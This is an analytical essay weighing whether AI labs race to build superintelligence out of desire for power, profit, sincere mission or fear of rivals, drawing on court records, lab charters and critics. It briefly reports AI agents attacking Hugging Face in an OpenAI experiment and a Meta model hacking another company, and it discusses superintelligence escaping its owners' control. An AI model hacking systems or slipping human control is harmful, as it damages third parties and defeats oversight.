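# Is the race to superintelligence driven by the pursuit of power or by humanitarian aims?

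## What is the dispute, and what evidence could settle it?

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build artificial intelligence that would surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task. Their leaders say they want to cure disease, spread prosperity or keep a dangerous technology in careful hands. Many observers do not believe them. In May 2026 a jury rejected a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had helped found it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, questioned the whole industry's motives in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. He asked whether anybody really believed that "love of humanity is driving any of this" and said the real motive was power.

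The remark states one side of the dispute, but it is weak evidence. The verdict didn't address anyone's motives, because the jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late. Aguirre is also not a neutral witness. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition on the technology, and The American Bazaar lists Musk among the institute's early supporters. In the same interview, Aguirre also blamed "the corrupting influence of large piles of money", and greed is a different motive from love of power. His suspicion is common. When CBS News asked Americans why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities picked more power for the companies as a top motive. That result measures public trust, and the companies' real motives could be better or worse than people think.

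### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Researchers differ on which humans it must match. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires parity with "the most competent humans". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses almost the same definition.

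People speak of a race in large part because of the possible jump from AGI to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, so that a modest lead could widen very fast. Some writers expect the loop to end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. Anyone who believes this has a reason to hurry, whatever they would use that advantage for.

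A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. California law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the strictest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. Governments also compete, or at least talk as if they do. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they judge that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence.

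Power here means the ability of a person, firm or state to decide outcomes for others without their consent. Thomas Hobbes defined it much more broadly in *Leviathan* (1651), where a man's power is "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", including riches, reputation and friends. By that definition, everyone who wants anything wants power, including cancer researchers, and Aguirre's remark would be true but uninformative.

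Torres (2026) also raises consent, objecting in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies deploy extremely dangerous technologies without asking the public. This objection could be right whatever the companies want, since a lab that built superintelligence purely to cure disease would still be deciding for everyone else. Such a lab would hold that power without having been driven by a wish for it, so the objection doesn't settle the dispute over motives.

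### Four drivers

At least four motives could keep a company or government in the race: desire for power, desire for profit, sincere belief in a mission, and fear of what a rival would do.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the pull of power after an attack on his home in April 2026, writing that AGI "has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it", meaning "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", as quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. The profit motive is easier to document. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a private journal in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and testified in 2026 to holding a stake worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). People often lump the two motives together because money and control each help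 to secure the other, but a person can care more about one than the other. Nonzero's *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor* argues that critics who attack Altman over wealth are "hating on the wrong part", because the worrying talent is his talent for gaining power.

The labs themselves say they are driven by belief in a mission. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, was chiefly interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. But Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns of utilitarians (people who want to maximise total well-being) at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. If that is accurate, proof that they sincerely believe in their mission should alarm everyone else.

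Fear of a rival can drive a race even when the rival's aims are humanitarian. Axios reports that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in large part to reach AGI before Google did, because Musk was obsessed with the idea of Hassabis and Google's bosses dominating the technology. By the same account, Hassabis was thinking mostly about medicine and science. States can reason in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) finds that the usual case for a national race rests on the assumption that some other country is already racing or soon will be.

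Hobbes named most of these motives in his three causes of quarrel. He wrote that competition makes men attack for gain, diffidence (distrust, in modern English) for safety, and glory for reputation. Gain corresponds to profit, distrust to fear, and glory to part of the desire for power. Hobbes's list leaves out belief in a mission, the only one of these motives that the labs use to make their public case.

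One person can hold both motives without contradiction. In the blog post where he wrote of the ring of power, Altman also called working towards prosperity for everyone a "moral obligation". Musk worried about AI in the hands of profit-seeking corporations, and by 2017 wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive with majority control, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Someone who trusts nobody else with a technology will want to control it for the sake of the mission, and may also enjoy the control.

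Motives also differ between groups. Investors can back a company for the return without sharing its founder's beliefs. Officials answer to a national interest, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that companies' incentives may diverge from those of their home state. Staff can oppose their employers. Twelve former OpenAI employees joined a court filing against the company's restructuring. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of Markov's life savings was in OpenAI shares and that a win for Musk could cost "a lot of money". OpenAI responded that some of the twelve by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The question of what "drives the race" may therefore need a different answer for each group, even within one company.

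### Why racing alone proves little

Hobbes also saw the main obstacle to inferring motives from conduct, which is that people who want more power and people who only fear losing what they have end up acting the same way. He wrote that people show "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", but that the cause is not always greed. Often a man "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that he already has without acquiring more.

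Consider two heads of frontier labs. One wants to rule. The other wants superintelligence to benefit everyone and is convinced that every rival would misuse it or build it carelessly. Both hire the best researchers, buy all the computing power they can and try to finish first. A little probability theory shows how weak a clue the racing is. An observation should change the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely each explanation made it:

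odds after = odds before × P(observation | power-seeker) ÷ P(observation | distrustful idealist)

Evidence about motives is useful when one explanation predicts it better than another, as some invented figures show. If the power-seeker would race in 95 cases out of 100 and the distrustful idealist in 90, an observer who began with even odds should move only to about 51 to 49 in favour of the power-seeker after seeing a lab race. But suppose the lab's head gives a veto to outsiders whom nobody at the lab can dismiss. If idealists would do this in 30 cases out of 100 and power-seekers in 5, even odds become six to one in favour of the idealist.

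Much of what lab leaders do fails this test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observed that the proposed limits depended on coordination across the industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. A frightened idealist would attach that condition to avoid handing the lead to someone worse, and a power-seeker would attach it to get credit for caution without giving anything up. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, interprets the appeal in terms of self-deception. Leaders may not know their own motives, so even their honest accounts could be wrong.

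### Ranking the evidence

Stated aims, the purposes that actors give in public, are the weakest kind of evidence, because actors with very different motives have reason to say the same things. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, from the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, counted 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries. The corporate projects active on safety typically said they wanted to benefit humanity. Corporate projects seldom mentioned profit, though the surveyors presumed that many sought it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from a familiar problem in the study of war and diplomacy, that nobody can credibly convey private information by words alone when listeners know of a reason to misstate it. A stated aim is stronger evidence when it embarrasses the speaker, as Altman's line about the ring does.

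Private documents rank higher as evidence because their writers were not addressing the public. Their main weakness is that outsiders mostly see them through lawsuits, where each side chooses which passages to quote. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journals through his suit against OpenAI. The Next Web reported that Brockman had described a public commitment to OpenAI's nonprofit mission as "a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes more of the entry, which is conditional: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared public purpose). Brockman was giving a reason not to make the promise. But OpenAI was the defendant, and its extract also has cuts. The longer text doesn't clear Brockman either, since he went on to write that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". The judge, Yvonne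 Gonzalez Rogers, thought that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". Diary entries also reflect the writer's mood at the time, and one evening's thoughts about a billion dollars do not show what drove decisions over the next nine years.

Costly choices, decisions that give up money, speed or control, come next. CSET distinguishes four ways in which a signal of intent can cost its sender something:

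- Tying hands: making a public commitment that is embarrassing to abandon, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs: paying from the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Instalment costs: accepting a price that falls due later and keeps falling due, such as continuing inspection.
- Reducible costs: paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into making models easier to interpret.

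Reducible costs show the weakness of the whole category. A lab that delays a product for safety's sake may gain a reputation that attracts customers, recruits and friendly regulators, which would make the sacrifice partly an investment. Labs can also loosen commitments meant to tie their hands. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites expert reviewers who said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds.

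A sacrifice is also evidence only about a person's desire for what they gave up. Altman told Congress that money was not the point, and for years he held no equity in OpenAI. This is evidence against greed but not against a desire for power, because a person can run a company without owning any of it. By the time Nonzero discussed the issue, there was already a report that Altman might receive shares worth around $10 billion, which would reduce the sacrifice.

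The best evidence is how labs behave when their mission conflicts with money or control. Several labs once banned military uses of their models, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Such cases are few, and most are ambiguous. A lab that drops a restriction can say that refusing would only have passed the work to a less scrupulous competitor, and sometimes this will be true. A company's decisions also result from bargaining among founders, investors, customers and governments, so they may not exactly match anyone's motives.

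### What would count against each driver

A desire for power would seem a less likely motive if a leader gave control to people they could not replace, and did so early and irrevocably, when they could have kept it. Sharing control after a court order or a funding crisis would not be evidence against that motive, because the leader would have had no other choice.

The claim that an actor is driven by profit is weaker if the actor gives up revenue to competitors and never makes it back another way. Markov, an employee who was willing to lose savings, is a small example. This is harder to test for a company, because it may take years to tell a sacrifice from a long-term investment.

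Someone who sincerely believes in a mission should not much mind who accomplishes it. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". A lab would therefore give evidence of insincerity if it obstructed a competitor that it had good reason to think safe and public-spirited, or if it repeatedly put money or control ahead of the mission. A single lapse under pressure would not be enough, because sincere people also lapse.

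An actor that races out of fear of its rivals should slow down when the threat from them fades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if no other actor plans to build AGI rapidly, a government has no urgent need to race. An actor that kept racing after good evidence that its rivals had stopped, or after gaining a lead they couldn't close, would have some other motive. Fear is still the hardest of the four motives to refute, because a frightened government or company can always suppose that the other side is hiding something. But it would have trouble explaining why it turned down a workable way to check.

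## Why do critics call it a contest for power?

Aguirre had worked out the argument behind his remark on the Musk trial a year earlier. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, lists nine things that people pursuing superintelligence hope to get from it, among them cures for disease, fusion energy and mind uploading. He then adds a tenth, power, because whoever controls the technology would decide who gets the other nine. Combined with Torres's complaint that nobody asked the public, the case runs roughly like this:

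1. The people building superintelligence expect it to give whoever controls it unmatched power.
2. They are pursuing it even though they say it could cause a catastrophe.
3. They have not asked the public, which would share the risk.
4. Narrower AI could deliver many of the benefits they promise, with less danger.
5. Therefore they must want something that narrower AI could not give them, and that is power.

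All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false. Critics argue that the pursuit of power best explains the builders' conduct, so their case is weaker if other explanations account for that conduct equally well.

### Do the builders expect power?

Aguirre finds it "abundantly clear" that the race is based on the idea that intelligence equals power. Altman's line about the "ring of power" supports this well, since he is describing the pull of a technology he is building. The evidence about governments is weaker. Aguirre says there is "no doubt" that some military and intelligence leaders privately ask how to get AGI first rather than how to avoid its dangers, but he cites nobody who heard them.

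He also thinks the expectation is mistaken. In his view, a superintelligent system would take power from its owners, and a contest between the United States and China would only determine which country it took over first. This doesn't contradict the premise, which concerns what the builders expect rather than what would happen.

Aguirre's written charge is milder than his remark after the trial. He says each racer expects to use the power for "ostensibly benevolent reasons", and he grants that some of the builders are altruists. Someone who fits that description could want power only to get cures to patients.

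James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that forecasts of superintelligence are political acts, which could give builders power even if the machine never arrived. In his account, an executive predicts that superintelligence is coming, that it may be deadly, and that only responsible people should build it. Money and researchers then move to the executive's project and away from other approaches to AI, and the prediction starts to come true because so many people have acted on it. The urgency also makes public deliberation look like a luxury. O'Sullivan writes that when tech leaders say nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us".

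This plausibly explains how a forecast brings influence, but it is much weaker evidence of intent, because a sincere person who warned of a danger would also gain influence. People who have no lab to promote make the same forecast, including Aguirre, who wants governments to forbid the technology. O'Sullivan also soon moves from power to profit, which he writes is "really what all this is about" when he discusses OpenAI. If the prophecy is mainly a way of raising money, some of the prophets may not believe it, and then the first premise is false of them.

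### Risk and consent

The people building the technology have called it dangerous. Aguirre notes that the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction. According to Torres, Amodei has put the chance that it kills everyone at 25%, and Musk has put it at 20%.

But this is weak evidence of a desire for power. Extinction would leave nobody to rule, so a power-seeker who believed those numbers would have a strong reason to hold back. Anyone who goes ahead must think that the potential gain justifies the risk or that somebody else will take the risk anyway, and an idealist could think either.

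The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the gamble a humanitarian defence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, all of whom will die of something, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Some invented figures show how this can be. Suppose a woman can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 400 if it goes well. If p is the probability that it kills her at once, going ahead gives her more expected years whenever

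(1 − p) × 400 > 40

which is true of any risk below 90%.

That sum compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Aguirre proposes waiting until it is safe, and he says "almost everyone" could still enjoy the rewards then. Suppose the risk is 20% today and ten years of safety work would halve it. Going ahead now gives the woman 320 expected years, while waiting gives her 370 if she is sure to survive the decade. Her dying father is not among Aguirre's "almost everyone", and waiting loses him nearly all he could have gained. So the answer depends on how quickly research reduces the risk and how much weight we give the old and the sick. Bostrom's models allow for progress in safety, and he isn't against every delay. According to the longer abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course for many settings is to reach AGI quickly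 and then pause briefly before full deployment.

A surgeon, however, needs the patient's consent, and Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* as a patient who hasn't given it. He is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and finds Bostrom's and Amodei's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation may show that a humanitarian could take the risk, but it doesn't show that they could take it on behalf of people who object.

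Torres's most telling example on consent dates from 2016, when Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was working on a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. OpenAI never set one up, and its directors now include technology executives, an investor and a retired general. Torres says that Altman was lying, but offers no evidence of what he intended in 2016, and people do abandon plans they once meant to carry out. OpenAI's failure to create the board still gives the critics some support, because an elected board would have moved some control to outsiders, and an idealist had more reason than a power-seeker to make that happen.

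Torres goes further and says that the public would probably vote to end the enterprise. The polling Torres cites doesn't establish this. In a 2026 Pew survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said the reverse. About 40% gave neither answer, and the question was about people's feelings rather than a ban. Torres's premise holds without a poll, since the companies plainly held no vote. But that doesn't by itself show a pursuit of power, because a builder who feared that a less careful rival wouldn't wait for the result might also skip the vote.

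### Could narrower AI deliver the benefits?

If the builders could do the same good by safer means, they would need to explain why they chose the dangerous route. Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to ban systems that combine all three at or above the top human level, and to encourage what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of them and stays under human control. AlphaGo, for example, was brilliant at Go but could do nothing else. Developers could also link several limited systems into a more capable whole, with people supervising how the parts work together.

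His main example is medicine. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he argues that biologists and chemists with powerful tools could make enormous progress without "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". To develop a new cancer drug, researchers have to find a protein to attack, design a compound that acts on it, check that the compound isn't poisonous, test it in patients, and then manufacture it. One specialised model could predict the protein's shape, another could propose compounds, and a third could estimate their toxicity, with chemists deciding at each stage what to try next. None of these models would need the ability to plan for itself or any information about finance or war. Some of this technology already exists. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), points out that the AI behind a Nobel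 Prize for work on proteins has very little to do with the large language models on which OpenAI and Anthropic have staked their futures.

Aguirre admits that the cure for all diseases would take longer on this path, and calls that "a real cost". The builders reply that general systems would bring such cures sooner and to more people. A contributor to the discussion of *The costs of caution* on the Effective Altruism Forum worked through the example of cancer. If AGI arrived in 2035, it might produce a cure by 2040 that would otherwise come in 2200. It might also find ways to prove a drug safe and effective without human trials, which are among the slowest steps. The drug would also reach more patients, because AGI's labour would be like having 100 million of the most competent people working full time on manufacturing and distribution.

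AGI saves 160 years in that example only if nothing else finds the cure before 2200. The relevant comparison is with good specialised tools. If they led to a cure in 2060, AGI would save 20 years. Millions of people die of cancer every year, so this would still be an immense benefit, but each year saved would have to justify a much larger share of the risk. The hope of doing without human trials is also speculative, and regulators would have to accept the substitute. General AI might make it easy to produce enough of the cure for everyone, but the AI's owner would still decide who received it.

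The premise looks defensible for many of the promised benefits, though probably not for all of them and not on the same schedule. Narrow tools seem unlikely to produce mind uploading, for example. But judging the builders' motives requires looking at what they believe about the alternatives. A lab head who thinks that relying on specialised tools would lead to decades of avoidable deaths may choose general AI out of compassion, even if Aguirre is right.

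Aguirre himself stresses that general AI also offers companies something besides power that tools do not, which is a share of the money employers now spend on wages. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and Aguirre says that AI companies don't expect individuals to pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but do expect employers to pay that much to replace a worker's labour. Labour accounts for a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion. He also says that companies are more open about this goal in private. If he is right, that is better evidence of a profit motive than anything he offers as evidence of a power motive. A company that chooses general AI over narrow tools may simply be seeking profit.

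### Profit, curiosity or belief?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, thinks that hardly anyone in the industry is thinking about the endgame. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that company owners pursue the research for short-term profit, while researchers work on whatever problems make them curious, such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos. If he is right, the power thesis starts from a false premise, because neither group is thinking about what superintelligence would let it do.

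Newport, a computer scientist and writer, came to almost the opposite view. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence and that nobody knows whether it is possible. But talking to sources connected with these companies has increasingly convinced him that the companies' commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. His example is a 2026 OpenAI experiment in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He says OpenAI was desperate for progress on a hacking test it regarded as a milestone towards superintelligence.

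Newport's technical doubts have become harder to sustain. A reader replied under his post that frontier models had failed almost completely at the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 and had mastered it by September. His report about belief doesn't depend on those doubts, since people can believe in a goal whether or not they can reach it, but it is weakened because he names none of his sources. He also concedes that OpenAI may have wanted a good score to impress investors before selling shares to the public, so the hacking episode fits Hinton's account nearly as well as his own.

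Hinton and Newport may partly be describing different people. Hinton was talking about the owners of large technology companies and about researchers in general, while Newport was talking about two labs whose founders set out to build AGI. Neither man offers evidence on whether owners keep paying for expensive projects with no product in sight, as a believer in AGI would but someone who cared only about the next few quarters would not.

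Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human biological limits, connects the rest. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, Gebru and Torres drew *The TESCREAL Bundle* from the writings of leading figures, published reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They conclude that transhumanism descends from eugenics, that its discriminatory attitudes persist, and that these ideologies drive the race to superintelligence even though not everyone in it shares them. On the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that the resulting systems centralise power while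 the language of "benefiting humanity" helps their makers evade accountability.

Their account does not fit well with the claim that the race is a contest for power. People who sincerely want to bring about a posthuman future have a mission, however repellent others find it, and power would be a means to it. The origins of an idea are also weak evidence about the motives of people who hold it a century later. Torres has since offered more direct evidence about individuals, including that Altman signed up with a company to have his brain preserved and digitised. That suggests he wants to live for a very long time, which is different from wanting to rule others.

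Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label picks out assumptions common in Silicon Valley but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Brennan gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres both count as TESCREAL. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects the technology to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Both assume that AI will shape the whole future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Since people who share these assumptions can disagree about whether to pause AI research, the assumptions can't by themselves explain why anyone races.

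### From expecting power to wanting it

The four premises are mostly sound, though there is some doubt about who really believes the first and how far the fourth extends. The argument is weakest in the step from the premises to the conclusion, because people foresee many results of their actions that they don't aim at. For example, a man who takes a job in the city expects to spend hours in traffic, but that isn't his reason for taking it.

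A builder might want power for its own sake, want it as a means of delivering cures, or regard it as an unwelcome result of building superintelligence before someone worse does. All three builders would expect superintelligence to confer power, and all three would take the risk, proceed without a vote and pass over narrower tools. Telling them apart requires a case in which a builder could have the benefits without the control, such as a merger in which the research continued under another leader. The reluctant builder would accept the merger with relief. The one who wanted power as a means might need persuading that the cures would still reach people, and the one who wanted it for its own sake would look for reasons to refuse.

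## What reasons do the builders give?

The heads of the labs mostly present themselves as reluctant builders who take control to keep it from someone worse. They also promise cures and prosperity, but those promises explain less about why the labs are racing than they seem to.

### The stated aims

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. Its researchers would publish their work, and it would share any patents with the world. It argued that the world needed another lab because, once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

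One sentence of that announcement has since changed. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), on the Future of Life Institute's website, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quoted the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". By June 2026 the word "safely" was missing from OpenAI's own page. This may be an editing slip, but it removes wording that gave OpenAI a reason to hold the technology back.

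In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity and that it would avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants the second. He attributes OpenAI's odder decisions, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively little revenue, to a belief in "universal prosperity", an aim so broad that it could justify almost any expansion.

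In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founders said they weren't confident that AI would go well and might prefer the change to take centuries. They gave several reasons for building advanced models anyway. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If advanced models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need to study them to prove it. Anthropic also said that if controlling AI turned out to be impossible, it would sound the alarm and try to stop the technology from being built.

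Google DeepMind's aims are scientific. Hassabis has long described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The lab can already point to AlphaFold, the protein model for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, though AlphaFold is a narrow tool of the kind Aguirre favours.

Musk launched xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe". He told Fox News that spring that an AI with this goal would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. But such an AI could still confine humans, as people do with interesting animals in zoos. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Musk still expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", though he also backs technology to enhance human brains.

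Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that he wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence and thinks safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) reported that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", the business that brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter and pays for its computing. Zuckerberg wants billions of people to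 have an agent that understands "everything you care about", which an advertising company has a commercial interest in knowing.

### Why they say they must lead

The promised cures don't explain why any particular lab should exist. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others "will do so nearly as fast". In that case the cures would also arrive nearly as fast without Anthropic. A lab that believes this can justify itself only by claiming that it would build the technology better than its rivals. The argument runs roughly like this:

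1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one lab does.
2. Whoever leads will have a lot of influence over how it turns out.
3. Our lab would be more careful or more public-spirited than whoever would otherwise lead.
4. Therefore our lab should try to lead.

Amodei supports the first premise by saying that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple and needs little more than data and computing power. He supports the second by predicting that self-improving AI will make a leader hard to catch. OpenAI made a related claim in its Charter, that it must be "on the cutting edge" because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

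Zuckerberg criticizes his rivals, writing that he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to destroy most jobs would rush to build it. He rejects the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power. But like his rivals, he concludes that his own side should lead. He says that large institutions will gain at the expense of individuals if other labs lead, whereas individuals will gain "if our beliefs and principles lead". He also argues that a lab which doesn't let its AI work on improving itself will fall behind, so Meta and like-minded companies must build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while reserving most of it for what people want.

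The argument also needs a premise that the builders seldom spell out, which is that the new lab won't make the race much more dangerous by joining it. Joining reduces the overall risk only if

P(our lab leads) × (risk if a rival leads − risk if we lead) > risk added by the extra competition

For example, if the chance of catastrophe is 20% when a rival leads and 10% when a more careful lab does, and the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of leading, then its greater care lowers the overall risk by about 3.3 percentage points. But if adding another competitor makes everyone hurry enough to raise the risk by four points, the world would have been safer had that lab stayed out. A lab with little chance of leading would have to be far more careful than its rivals to offset the risk from the extra haste.

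Anthropic recognised this problem. In *Core views* it wrote that it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that in 2022 it had kept the first version of its Claude model for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei later said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. This supports the first premise, since one lab's restraint seems to have delayed the race by a few months at most. But Anthropic then released Claude too, which gave the other labs another competitor to worry about.

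### Amodei's version for democracies

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), applies the same reasoning to countries. He sees no strong reason to think AI will naturally favour democracy, and worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the contest. Amodei hopes that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

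Amodei proposes to pursue power for a humanitarian purpose. He writes that democracies need to "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, and gives his fear of a global dictatorship as the reason. Many of the people living under those terms would not have agreed to them, and people outside those democracies would have cause to fear his proposal even if he is entirely sincere.

By January 2026 Amodei had become more guarded about his own side. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, then democracies that are strong in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say. He wants to forbid democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He also gives a second reason for denying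 chips to China, which is to gain a few years that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. That is a better reason for wanting a lead than dominance, but the two aims conflict, because every month spent on caution shortens the lead. He wants democracies to build carefully and still stay far enough ahead to beat the autocracies "comfortably".

Anthropic has since stated the aim more bluntly, writing in a later paper on how things might stand in 2028 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". But by September he was asking for a slowdown, and Altman made a similar case in an interview that Umoh described. Amodei may have changed his mind as the danger grew. But if the heads of the leading labs are willing to slow down together, superintelligence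 is less inevitable than the first premise assumes, at least at the pace they had been setting.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the entente in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". If Aguirre is right that superintelligence would take power from its owners, the coalition would lose control even if it built superintelligence first. Amodei replies to such arguments that AI turning against people is a real risk, but that nobody can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the winner could control what it built, which good intentions would not ensure.

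### Labs founded against other labs

The "better us than them" argument also helped create several labs now competing. DeepMind was founded first, in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email that later came out in litigation, that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email was private, but Altman was also trying to win Musk's support. They announced OpenAI seven months later.

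Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where Amodei and several colleagues had measured how AI improves with more data and computing power, and had led the work on GPT-3, an early large language model. They left at the end of 2020 because, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, they didn't think OpenAI's leaders were "taking these things seriously". Musk had also left OpenAI, after failing to get control of it. In 2023 he presented xAI as a third option beside OpenAI and Google, neither of which he trusted.

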